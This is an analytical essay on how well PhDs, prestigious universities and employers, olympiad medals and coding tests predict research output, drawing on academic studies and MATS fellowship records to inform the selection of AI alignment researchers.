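However, a PhD takes years, and students spend them meeting the standards of another field. Brass and colleagues report that the average MD-PhD grew from 6.7 years for 1975–1984 graduates to 8.3 years for 2005–2014 graduates, and they attribute part of the increase to pressure to publish several papers in high-impact journals. In machine learning, a reviewer may want a better benchmark score when a safety team wants to know why a method fails. Many people who could do the research also never start a PhD, because they can't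 afford to or would rather take a job.

Years of training can even count against a PhD graduate when a selector is choosing among newcomers. An applicant without a PhD who writes up a project as well as a PhD graduate after only six months of research experience has reached the same level with much less practice. That applicant may be the better choice if the selector cares about how good people will be at research in three years.

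### Research leads and engineers

80,000 Hours sees practice in setting a research agenda as the main benefit of a PhD, and this practice matters most for research leads. But many PhD students work on a problem their supervisor picked, so for a lead role it helps to ask who chose the question and what the student did when the first plan failed. Someone who set their own direction for two years at a company has similar experience without a PhD.

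In engineering-heavy roles, other people often choose the research question, and much of the work is building and running experiments quickly. A short coding task tests more of that job than of a research lead's, so a PhD adds less information about the candidate. Employers don't separate engineering and research roles consistently. Anthropic has advertised a post that combines engineering on large language models with leading small research projects, and it listed a master's or PhD among the qualifications. Anthropic says on its careers page that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering, and it tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews.

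## Do prestigious universities and employers predict research output?

People at famous universities publish more on average than people elsewhere, and someone choosing alignment researchers may expect the same of people from famous companies. In both cases, the reason may be that the person is unusually able or that their workplace would make any able person more productive. The selector needs to know which, because the applicant will no longer work there.

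### How strongly selectors favour famous universities

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* reports that about a fifth of US universities trained 80% of the faculty who hold American doctorates. *Where You Earn Your PhD Matters*, by Jepson and Hatemi, covers the 122 US political science departments that award PhDs. Graduates of 12 of them hold more than half of the faculty positions, and graduates of the bottom half hold less than 5%.

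Such a wide gap could arise without a huge difference in ability or a lot of favouritism. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* uses a statistical model to show that a small average difference in ability can become a many-fold difference in placement when the hiring bar is high.

For example, if ability in two groups of graduates follows bell curves of the same width, and the first group's average is half a standard deviation higher, a random member of the first group is more able than a random member of the second about 64% of the time. If employers hire everyone above the second group's average, they take 69% of the first group and 50% of the second, a ratio of 1.4. With a cutoff that only 1% of the second group pass, 3.4% of the first group pass, a ratio of 3.4. With a cutoff that 6% of the second group pass,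 close to the share of MATS applicants who got an offer in summer 2026, the ratio is 2.4.

So if a fellowship is full of elite graduates, we can't infer that its selectors favoured famous names, or that elite graduates are, on average, much more able than the rest.

### Economics PhD applicants

In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) examined 6,320 applications to one leading economics PhD programme from 2013 to 2019 and looked up where the applicants went next. About 9.5% had studied at an "Ivy Plus" college (the eight Ivy League universities, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). Of these, 44.4% entered a top-ten economics programme, compared with about 18% of other applicants and 20.7% of all applicants. Still, about four-fifths of those who entered a top-ten programme had studied at other colleges.

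Ivy Plus applicants also had stronger applications. Their average verbal GRE score was at the 92nd percentile, compared with the 79th for the whole pool. Bai and colleagues combined each applicant's GRE results into one score, and the referees' ratings and letters into another. They then estimated how much each score and an Ivy Plus degree changed the odds of admission, holding the other measured factors constant.

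An Ivy Plus degree multiplied the odds of admission by about 2.2, compared with about 3.6 in the raw figures. It would raise an applicant's 18% chance to about 33%. Scoring one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by 1.9 for test scores and by 2.9 for referees' scores. Bai and colleagues say in their summary that the college had a larger effect than these measures of individual achievement, but for admission that is true only of the test scores.

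To test whether the selectors' preference made sense, Bai and colleagues followed the 2,456 people who applied from 2013 to 2015, of whom 52 became assistant professors at top-ten departments. Applicants with an Ivy Plus degree had roughly twice the odds of getting one of these jobs, about the same increase as for applicants whose referees' score was one standard deviation higher. Among people who had attended similarly ranked PhD programmes, those with an Ivy Plus degree had about 1.5 times the odds. These estimates are rough because only 52 people got such jobs.

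Bai and colleagues reason that if admissions committees had overrated Ivy Plus graduates, those graduates should have done worse on the job market. They did better, so the committees may have been right to favour people who had already got through a very selective undergraduate admissions process.

But hiring committees can also see the undergraduate college on a CV. If admissions and hiring committees both overrate the same colleges, graduates of those colleges will have an advantage at both stages even if they are no better at research. Bai and colleagues also measured jobs, not publications. They conclude only that they can't rule out that the committees used the information efficiently and fairly.

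Some evidence suggests that employers rely less on a university's name when they have a better measure of ability. Bai and colleagues describe how Colombia introduced a national college exit exam, which let strong students from lesser-known universities show employers their ability. Graduating from an elite programme then mattered less for people entering the job market.

### Where people trained and where they work

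People who trained at prestigious universities often work at them too, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of training there from the effect of working there. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) separates these effects by matching pairs of computer scientists, using data on 2,453 faculty at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. The paper measures a department's prestige by how well the department placed its own graduates in faculty jobs at other prestigious departments.

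Way and colleagues made two comparisons using pairs of researchers matched on traits such as age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training. In the first, both researchers worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had a PhD from a more prestigious university. In the second, both had similarly prestigious PhDs and similar records before they were hired, but one worked at a more prestigious department.

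| What differed within the pair | Papers in the first five years | Citations in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| One person trained at a more prestigious department | No clear difference; that person published more in 52.1% of pairs | 301 more on average |
| One person worked at a more prestigious department | 5.1 more on average; that person published more in 57.4% of pairs | 344 more on average |

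The prestige of the workplace therefore predicted how much people published, but the prestige of the PhD department didn't. Both predicted citations, which may partly reflect the attention that famous institutions get. The advantage of a better workplace was far from certain for any one person, since 57.4% isn't much above the 50% expected by chance. The median gain in citations was only 112, so a minority of pairs with very large gaps must have raised the average.

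Way and colleagues then tested four explanations for the higher output at prestigious departments, mostly using data on 555 faculty who didn't yet have tenure:

- Departments might hire people who are already more productive. But for every ten places higher in the ranking, new hires had published only 0.28 more papers over the previous five years.
- Departments might expect more of their staff. If so, new hires should have moved towards their colleagues' typical output, but only 39.1% ended up closer to that than to their own earlier output.
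- Departments might keep only the most productive people. But people left prestigious and less prestigious departments at similar rates, and about 72% were still at their first department in 2017.
- Departments might make it easier to do research. This was the explanation left over, and output was indeed higher at departments with more doctoral students per professor.

Computer science is the field in these studies closest to empirical alignment work, so the result deserves some weight. But everyone in the data had already become a professor. If a department hires one person from a famous PhD programme and another from an obscure one, the second probably needed something else to impress the committee, such as better papers or a very strong letter. The two may then publish equally because the committee chose people of equal ability. A prestigious PhD could still be some evidence of ability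 among applicants in general, many of whom no committee would hire.

The comparison of workplaces has a similar weakness. A hiring committee might notice promise that isn't visible in a publication count, so a more prestigious department might hire the more promising of two people with matching records. Way and colleagues acknowledge this, but think such promise should usually have shown up in earlier output too.

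### Larger research groups

Way's co-authors Larremore and Clauset later worked with Zhang, Wapman and colleagues on *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022), a study of what prestigious departments provide. It used data on 78,802 faculty in 25 disciplines at 262 US universities. Faculty in the most prestigious departments published about twice as many papers a year as those in the least prestigious.

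Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into those written with members of their research group, such as students and postdocs, and all others. In the 12 disciplines where professors normally publish with their groups, professors published 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the other 13. Without the papers written with group members, the figures are almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78.

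In the 12 disciplines studied, the most prestigious tenth of departments had on average about four times as many funded students and postdocs per professor to staff research groups as the least prestigious tenth. Among professors who had worked with the same number of group members over their careers, those in the more and less prestigious halves of departments had published nearly the same number of papers with those members.

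To test whether departments cause groups to grow, Zhang and colleagues compared 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Three to four years later, those who had moved to departments with more funded students and postdocs had, on average, 0.9 more group members than similar professors who had moved to departments with fewer. This comparison measured group size, not the number of papers. The claim that larger groups produce more papers comes from the correlations, and Zhang and colleagues say their data can't establish causes as a randomised trial could.

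Extra staff also don't seem to explain the whole difference. With each decile of department prestige, professors published about 0.06 more papers a year with group members and 0.04 more without them, so about 40% of the increase was in papers that no group member co-wrote. Zhang and colleagues call this part modest and have no explanation for it. It could be due to ability, lighter teaching or better colleagues.

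The advantage in staff was also smaller in computer science than in the other group-based fields. The most prestigious tenth of departments had 13.2% of the field's funded students and postdocs, not much above an even share of 10%, compared with 31.6% in biology. A count of funded staff leaves out computing power, which may help a machine-learning researcher more than a few extra students would.

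The most relevant result for newcomers is that students and postdocs at more prestigious departments published only slightly more with their professors, by about 0.0075 papers a year for each decile of prestige. The difference between the bottom and top deciles is therefore about 0.07 papers a year, or one extra paper every 15 years. So if a student at a prestigious department has more papers than most, the department's prestige alone probably doesn't explain it.

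We should be careful with this figure. Zhang and colleagues identified group members from publications, so students who published nothing with a professor don't appear in the data, and such students may be more common at some universities than others. The count also doesn't measure how good the papers were.

### Does the output follow the person?

Suppose researchers at a famous laboratory average ten papers in five years, and researchers elsewhere average six. Suppose also that ability accounts for one paper of the four-paper difference, and assistants, equipment and well-connected colleagues account for the other three.

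If people from both groups then join the same alignment fellowship, where everyone gets similar mentoring and computing time, those from the famous laboratory lose the advantage that was worth three papers. They should still do a little better on average, but a selector who expected the old gap to continue would overestimate the new gap by a factor of four.

The laboratory's help can even reverse the ranking of two people. With these numbers, someone who wrote nine papers at the famous laboratory might have written only six without its help, but would rank above someone who wrote eight elsewhere if judged by publication count. For this reason, Way and colleagues warn against directly comparing the output of faculty at different universities. Someone selecting alignment researchers faces the same problem when comparing an applicant who had a large computing budget and a famous supervisor with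 one who worked alone on a rented graphics card.

One reply is that the famous laboratory chose its staff from many applicants. Even if working there fully explains why they are more productive than other professors, they had the ability to be selected, and they keep it when they leave. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang likewise argue in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* that elite universities pay high salaries because they hire the most valued faculty, not because they overpay.

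This reply is correct but incomplete, because a salary reflects what universities will pay for someone, which may include the value of a reputation that earlier employers helped to build. Garro-Marín and colleagues also found that faculty were as likely to move to a less prestigious university as to a more prestigious one, and that their salaries rose either way. They suspect that this is partly because a professor's productivity is easy to see. If so, a university can judge an established professor by their record without relying on the name of their current employer. A newcomer has hardly any record, so the name of their university or employer is more useful, but whoever admitted or hired them also had much less evidence to go on.

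The reply is therefore more convincing for a research post on a team that tests people on open-ended problems than for a university place won at eighteen, though the results for economics applicants suggest that the university place is still some evidence. Assessors can also easily count the same advantage twice, by crediting an applicant for a famous laboratory and again for the long publication list that the laboratory helped them produce.

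### What an employer's name leaves out

The same reasoning applies to companies. The star analysts studied by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda did worse after changing firms, especially if they moved alone, and people usually join a fellowship alone. An engineer from a large AI company may also have relied on internal software for training models and on colleagues who could fix it. They will lose some speed when they have to use public tools, although a good engineer should recover part of it by learning them.

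An employer's name also doesn't show what the person did there. A large AI company looks for different abilities when it hires someone to design experiments, keep servers running or sell subscriptions. Even two people with the same job title may have done very different work, if one chose what to investigate and the other ran experiments that a manager specified. Seniority matters too, because someone who spent a year as a junior member of a successful team may have contributed little to its success.

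A selector often can't check this by reading the person's work, since companies keep much of it confidential. It makes more sense to ask a few specific questions on the application form:

- What was your role, and which important decisions did you make yourself?
- Which tools, computing resources and colleagues did you depend on?
- What went wrong, and how did you find out?
- Who supervised you closely enough to confirm this?

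An applicant can answer these questions without revealing company secrets, and a selector can read the answers in a few minutes. Applicants can still exaggerate, so the referee's account matters. If the selector mainly worries that an applicant's skill depends on their old employer, a short task using public tools would test that.

An employer's name is most useful when the new job closely resembles the old one, as with implementation jobs at AI companies, which those companies largely fill with their own engineers. Even then, a person's previous role is a better guide than the company's name to whether they have done this kind of work.

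### Where MATS applicants' referees work

MATS has published figures on affiliation, but they cover applicants' referees rather than the applicants themselves. Each applicant to cohort 10.0 could name up to two referees, and MATS used an AI system to sort the referees by where they worked. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often applicants with each kind of referee were ranked by at least one stream.

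The last column of the table makes the comparison fairer by leaving out the 412 applicants without a referee in the data. MATS collected references at Stage 2, so many people who dropped out or failed earlier had none, and streams ranked only three of the 412. The adjusted figures can be worked out from MATS's counts.

| Where at least one referee works | Applicants | Share ranked | Share of all other applicants ranked | Share of others with a referee ranked |
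|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

Applicants with a referee in the AI industry seem to have a small advantage in the raw figures, but not in the adjusted ones. Those with a referee at an AI safety organisation are still more than twice as likely to be ranked after adjustment. MATS describes government referees as a negative sign, but its figures show a positive difference.

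We can't tell from the table why applicants with safety referees succeed more often. They have probably already worked in the field, which might make them better candidates. Mentors may also trust the referee, since they could see the references when they ranked applicants. Bai and colleagues found something similar in economics. Some referees had written for several applicants in the data, and they distinguished more sharply between strong and weak candidates. Applicants with three such referees had about 4.4 times the odds of admission of applicants with none, even when their test scores and the scores referees gave them were the same. These referees were more often prominent economists, so committees may also have been impressed by their names.

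There is a little evidence that the prominence of a student's referees predicts research output. According to Bai and colleagues, Grove and Wu (2007) found that economics students with more prominent referees tended to publish more in the long run. That may be because prominent economists recognise talent, attract talented students, or continue to help the students they recommend.

Even so, having a safety referee only weakly predicts whether MATS streams will rank an applicant, because 140 of the 189 ranked applicants didn't have one. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached Stage 3, whether someone had a safety referee predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.568, only a little better than chance. All the referee information together gave an AUC of 0.629.

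MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers how well fellows did, rather than whether they were ranked, using data on 86 fellows from the previous cohort, 9.0. The 32 with a referee at a safety organisation received an average evaluation of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other fellows. The 21 with a referee in the AI industry did slightly worse than the rest (7.19 against 7.52), as did the 40 with a referee in academic AI or machine learning (7.18 against 7.67).

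These differences are small, and MATS doesn't report whether they could be due to chance. All the fellows had also passed selection, and mentors may have accepted some weaker applicants because they had an impressive referee, which would make such referees look less useful than they are. But mentors score fellows partly on their knowledge of AI safety, so a fellow who had already worked in the field might get a higher evaluation without being a better researcher.

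MATS also tested whether a safety referee helped predict mentor evaluations beyond the scores its central reviewers had given 59 of the fellows. The scores alone accounted for 18.3% of the variation in those evaluations, and adding the referee left that figure unchanged.

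## Do mathematics and programming competitions predict research output?

An olympiad result has some advantages over a degree or an employer's name. All contestants face the same problems on the same day, without a supervisor, a research budget or famous colleagues. The organisers publish the results, so researchers can track what everyone who took part did later, including people who never went into research.

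### How the contests work

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes the rules of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each country can send up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two consecutive days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems in geometry, number theory, algebra or combinatorics. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. About half the contestants win medals, with roughly one gold for every two silvers and three bronzes, so about one in twelve wins gold.

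The IOI awards medals in the same ratio. Countries send up to four students. On each of two days, the students typically have five hours to solve three problems by writing programs in C++.

Very few people reach the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In the United States, the best students in a set of open contests sit a second exam, the top 500 in that exam enter the national olympiad, and six make the IMO team. About 50 people a year win gold at the IMO. Making the team is much harder in some countries than in others, so a contestant's score is more informative than their participation.

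### IMO scores and later mathematics

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They looked up who had earned a mathematics PhD and counted each person's mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field, and who had won a Fields Medal, a prize for mathematicians aged 40 or under.

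The last column of the table shows how each outcome changed with one more point at the IMO, after adjusting for the contestant's country and year.

| Outcome | Average for all participants | Change with each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics PhD | 22% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Mathematics PhD from a top-ten university | 7% | +0.5 percentage points |
| Mathematics publications | 3.3 | +2.6% |
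| Citations | 34.6 | +4.3% |
| Speaker at the International Congress | 0.9% | +0.12 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | about 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

Scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so someone one standard deviation above the average was about 11 percentage points more likely to get a mathematics PhD. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.28, which is high for a single exam taken years earlier by people who were already among the best in their country.

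In Agarwal and Gaule's online appendix, each point scored on the two hardest problems predicted percentage increases in publications and citations about 1.8 times as large as those predicted by a point on the other four.

Much of the link between scores and publications exists because high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule measured output as the logarithm of publications plus one, which averaged 0.43 across all participants. If those without a mathematics PhD published almost no mathematics, the average for the 22% with one was about 2. Each extra point scored is associated with one more mathematics PhD per hundred participants, which would add about 0.02 to the overall average. The total increase per point is 0.026, so by this rough estimate, entry into mathematics accounts for about three-quarters of it.

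The remaining quarter matters more to someone choosing among applicants for alignment research. It amounts to nearly 3% more publications per point among people with a mathematics PhD. *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, also found that among IMO participants who became mathematicians, stronger performers were more productive.

Agarwal and Gaule then compared 145 gold medallists and 520 silver or bronze medallists who had earned a mathematics PhD to about 89,000 people who earned one between 1990 and 2010. On average, medallists published more and were cited more than even the 9,049 graduates of top-ten departments, and gold medallists did best. The gap was far wider for exceptional achievements. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten department.

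The multiple of fifty is imprecise because fewer than a dozen people in the IMO sample won a Fields Medal. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the prize's age limit may also favour people who start early.

### Does winning a medal help?

A medal could lead to later success by impressing universities or giving the winner confidence. If so, the score would predict research output partly because other people had rewarded it.

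Agarwal and Gaule tested whether medals themselves help by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. Contestants on either side of that line should be about equally able, so a sudden jump in later success at the cut-off would suggest that the better medal had helped.

Mathematics PhDs and publications show no clear jump at the olympiad medal cut-offs. Across all three medals, contestants just above a cut-off were 1.4 percentage points more likely to get a mathematics PhD than those just below, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to +6.3. For publications, the interval runs from roughly 13% fewer to 15% more. At the bronze cut-off alone, winning a medal seemed to lower the probability of a PhD by 11 percentage points, which is hard to explain except as chance.

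In *Invisible geniuses*, a VoxEU summary for general readers, Agarwal and Gaule report no difference between people who narrowly won a medal and people who narrowly missed one. The appendix supports only the weaker claim that a medal probably has no large effect. Everyone in the comparison had been to the IMO, so the comparison can't show whether years of training for the contest make people better at research.

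### Medallists and major science prizes

Agarwal and colleagues extended the work to olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and informatics. They checked a list of 37,244 participants against 2,125 people who won at least one of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023.

In this 2024 draft, one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize. Caltech had the highest rate of the ten leading universities in the comparison, at one in 862 undergraduates. The university figures include people who enrolled as late as 2009, while the olympiad figures stop at 2003, so some of the university graduates had less time to win a prize. If the yearly intakes were equal, leaving out the last six years would raise Caltech's rate by at most a quarter, which is much smaller than the fifteen-fold difference.

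Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) revised the main figures upwards in a later version with the same title.

| | 2024 draft | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prizes won by olympiad medallists | 5% | 10% |
| Medallists' success rate compared with top-university graduates | 10 times | 20 times |
| IMO gold medallists who win a prize | 1 in 56 | 3 in 100 |
| IMO gold medallists' success rate compared with MIT alumni | 40 times | 60 times |

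The draft refers to "major" prizes and the later version to the world's "most prestigious" ones, so a different list of prizes may explain the change. The advantage is large in both versions, but its exact size seems to depend on the researchers' choices. Agarwal and Gaule also have a stake in the result. According to the IMF's *The Talent Equation* (2025), they created the Global Talent Fund and a programme that gives scholarships and mentoring to talented young people.

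The draft also shows large differences between subjects. IMO gold medallists won prizes at about 70 times the rate of graduates of the ten universities, and IOI gold medallists at about 17 times the graduates' rate. Agarwal and colleagues found no prizes among biology olympiad participants and only one among chemistry participants.

Doctorates are a more ordinary measure of success. Agarwal and colleagues looked up the top 100 scorers in each of the five olympiads in 2000 and found that 58% had earned a doctorate. The share was about 65% in mathematics, physics and chemistry, 48% in biology and 46% in informatics. Only about 1% of Americans have a doctorate, but a comparison with other strong science students would be more useful.

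### What it means to have a medal, or not to have one

These figures measure both how likely a medallist is to do exceptional research and how many exceptional researchers were medallists, two quantities that are easy to confuse.

An IMO gold medal is strong evidence in a person's favour because medallists are many times more likely than other people to win a major prize, but their chance is still small. It was 1 in 56 in the draft and 3 in 100 in the later version. IMO participants won only 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, so about 87% went to people who had never competed there. Since almost nobody competes in the IMO, learning that someone didn't compete multiplies their chance of winning such a prize by about 0.87, so the lack of a medal is very weak evidence against them.

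The 87% is probably too high for today's newcomers, because many recent prizewinners left school when the olympiads were much smaller. In 1985, all five contests together had about 345 participants from 38 countries, compared with 1,800 in 2022. Two of the four 2026 Fields Medalists had won gold at the IMO (IMO, 2026). But even if half of all future prizewinners were IMO participants, not having competed would only halve someone's chance. Many able students also never have the opportunity to compete.

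Prizes also make the difference between medallists and other people look larger than it would for ordinary good research. As with graduates of elite universities, a modest difference in averages becomes a many-fold difference at a very high standard. If scientific achievement follows a bell curve of the same width among Caltech graduates and IMO gold medallists, the two prize rates imply that the medallists' average is about 0.95 standard deviations higher. This gives the following shares.

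| Standard reached | Caltech graduates | IMO gold medallists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major science prize | 0.12% | 1.8% | 15 |
| Top tenth of Caltech graduates | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| Top half of Caltech graduates | 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

Only the first row comes from data, and real achievement is unlikely to follow a neat bell curve. Still, the pattern suggests that a medal is much more useful to a funder looking for one extraordinary mathematician than to a fellowship selecting a hundred competent researchers.

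### Are early stars and later stars the same people?

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review published in *Science* in December 2025, seems to be evidence against such a link. Güllich, Barth and colleagues combined data on 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, sport and chess. They report that early stars and later stars in sport and chess are nearly 90% different people, and that among the very best adults, those with the highest peak performance tended to have done less well early on.

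The 90% figure is easy to misread. Güllich and colleagues calculated the overlap between the two groups as a share of everyone who belonged to either. In Olympic sports, 18% of international-level juniors reached the same level as adults, and 28% of international-level adults had reached it as juniors. The overlap is therefore

1 / (1/0.18 + 1/0.28 − 1) ≈ 12%

so the groups are about 88% different. But juniors who reached international championships had 49 times the odds of other athletes of reaching them as adults. Most adult stars still came from the other group, because it contained more than 99% of young athletes. This matches the pattern for IMO medals and mathematics prizes.

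The largest possible overlap is also small when one group is much larger than the other. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. Even if all those children became top earners, the groups would still be 80% different.

The claim about the very best adults casts more doubt on the use of early results. Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who hadn't won, and found that the laureates' work had ranked lower for citations early in their careers. They also cite a study of 45 German laureates and 307 winners of the country's highest national science award. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students, took longer to become full professors, and had more experience in other disciplines and professions. In chess, players ranked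 in the world's top three had lower ratings at 14 than players ranked fourth to tenth, but the comparison covers only 24 people.

Critics think that how people were selected for these samples could produce the negative relationship. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population and that looking only at elite performers reverses the correlation. Alex Dimakis makes a similar criticism in a post quoted on bubbles.town, and the preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* warns that elite samples are already selected for the success that researchers want to explain.

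For example, suppose scientists get Nobel nominations partly for their early reputation and partly for the quality of their best work. A scientist without an early reputation then needs better work to get nominated. Among nominees, those who were less successful early on will tend to have done better work later, even if early success predicts better work among scientists in general.

Güllich and colleagues reply that range restriction can't explain a negative relationship. They are right if people enter the sample only because of their peak performance, since in a simple bell-curve model this would weaken a positive correlation but not reverse it. But if early success also helps people get into the sample, as it plausibly does with nominations and national awards, this selection can make the correlation negative.

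A selector has to predict later success from early results. Agarwal and Gaule studied this by following everyone who had competed, and they found that those with higher scores produced more research. Güllich and colleagues started with people who had already succeeded and looked back, so a selector doesn't need to settle this dispute. Their review is a better argument against treating slow early progress as a bad sign, or against marking down an applicant who spent years in another field.

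### Programming contests

People often cite a talk by Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, as evidence against contest winners. In the talk, which circulated widely in 2015, he said that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance at Google. He suggested that contest winners were used to working fast, while the job rewarded people who took time to get things right.

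Norvig later corrected this in a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site. He wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who checks many rare characteristics will find some that correlate with performance by chance. For example, a company that tests a hundred irrelevant characteristics at the 5% significance level should expect about five false findings.

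Even if the correlation had been real, it wouldn't have shown that contest winners were worse applicants. Google could measure only the people it had hired, and interviewers may have overlooked other weaknesses in contest winners.

The IOI figures are more encouraging, but they come from very few cases. In the 2024 draft, Agarwal and colleagues counted only ten major prizes, in any field, won by IOI participants. Bronze medallists seemed to do slightly better than silver medallists, which suggests the data are very noisy. The low share of IOI top scorers with doctorates may also be a poor measure of their research ability, because a good programmer can do research at a technology company without one. Agarwal and colleagues note that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in olympiads. Three examples can't establish how often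 contestants succeed, but they do show that counting doctorates and science prizes misses some important careers in AI.

### A grant for olympiad winners

At least one funder concerned with AI risk has used olympiad results to decide whom to reach. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to Mikhail Yagudin, who planned to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel about scientific reasoning, to the winners of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad.

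Oliver Habryka, who wrote the fund's explanation, argued that mathematics olympiads select strongly for intelligence and more weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. He also thought contestants were young enough to change their plans, since many hadn't yet chosen a university. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that anyone could read the novel online for free, and some doubted it was the best book for the purpose.

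Most of these objections concern the book, not the choice of readers. The prize data give some support to that choice, because a book costs little and the grant could be worthwhile even if the fund was wrong about nearly everyone who received one. A fellowship place costs far more and takes up a mentor's time, so the same data are a weaker reason to give one to a medallist. The grant also depended on the novel leading readers to do useful research, and the olympiad studies provide no evidence about that.

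### What carries over to alignment

Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that olympiad problems differ from research problems. Contestants know that a solution exists, have only a few hours, and can't consult books or other people. Mathematicians also have to develop concepts and decide what might be true before they try to prove it.

The difference between competitions and research is greater in alignment, where researchers don't agree on which problems matter. Someone may spend weeks on an interpretability question before finding out that it was badly posed, or that an apparently good result came from a bug. A medal shows that a person can reason accurately about hard problems chosen by someone else, and probably that they practised for years. It provides little evidence about whether they choose good problems or give up on bad ones in time.

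The prize data also suggest that the advantage is concentrated in mathematics. The draft's figures imply that about 600 of the roughly 2,100 prizes were in mathematics. IMO participants won 12.6% of those, but only 11 of the other 1,500 or so (less than 1%). Many of the most able contestants become mathematicians, so they had fewer chances to win prizes in other fields, and 11 is still a lot for a contest with a few hundred entrants a year. But it would be a mistake to apply the seventy-fold figure to a field in which most of the work is neither mathematics nor likely to win a science prize.

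A medal should therefore count most in theoretical alignment work, such as agent foundations, where researchers need to find and check difficult proofs. It should count less in empirical work, which depends more on designing experiments and writing reliable software. An IOI medal is more relevant to writing software, though contest programs are short and nobody has to maintain them. MATS's timed coding test, covered in the next section, provides more direct evidence on how well this kind of skill predicts fellowship performance.

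AI systems can now solve many olympiad problems. xquant's *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* quotes Alex Wei of OpenAI, who reported that an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Three former medallists marked its proofs, and its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for gold. The ability to solve such problems quickly may therefore be less useful to a research team than it used to be. However, a medal still shows what a person could do alone in an exam room, whereas a selector may not know how much of a good take-home test the applicant did.

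## What the records of one alignment fellowship show

MATS's records come closer to a direct test of what credentials predict in alignment than studies of economists, doctors, mathematicians and computer scientists do. MATS has compared the applications of fellows in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 with the scores their mentors later gave them and with whether they went on to publish.

MATS produced these comparisons on 10 May 2026 as part of a set of 31 analyses, which also supplied most of the earlier figures on applicants and referees. The set is an unsigned web report that has not been peer-reviewed, and many of its results are based on fewer than 100 people. An AI system probably did some of the work. A method note in MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* refers to CLAUDE.md, a file that usually holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant.

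MATS's written conclusions don't always match its tables. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides applicants who reached the last stage into ten groups by composite score and concludes that streams essentially never ranked anyone in the bottom few groups. Its table shows that streams ranked 19% of the lowest group, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* says that control streams gave mathematics a strongly negative weight, but the weight in its table is slightly positive. The tables are safer to rely on, though they may contain errors too.

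Education level is the only credential that MATS compared with fellows' performance. MATS did not test whether an applicant's university, olympiad results or employer predicts anything in any of the 31 analyses, although it did look at where referees work.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

Applicants to cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 took a coding test from the testing company CodeSignal. Their scores are the closest thing in the records to programming contest results, since both come from solving short, well-defined problems under a time limit, though a test score isn't a credential. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with mentor evaluations.

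| Cohort | Applicants tested | Accepted | AUC for acceptance (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and an evaluation | ρ with mentor evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted acceptance fairly well, but this is partly circular because reviewers had the scores when they chose whom to accept. MATS also counted cheaters' scores as zero, which would raise the AUC if MATS then rejected them.

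Among the people admitted, mentors rated higher scorers no better than lower scorers. MATS gives no intervals for these correlations. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.06.

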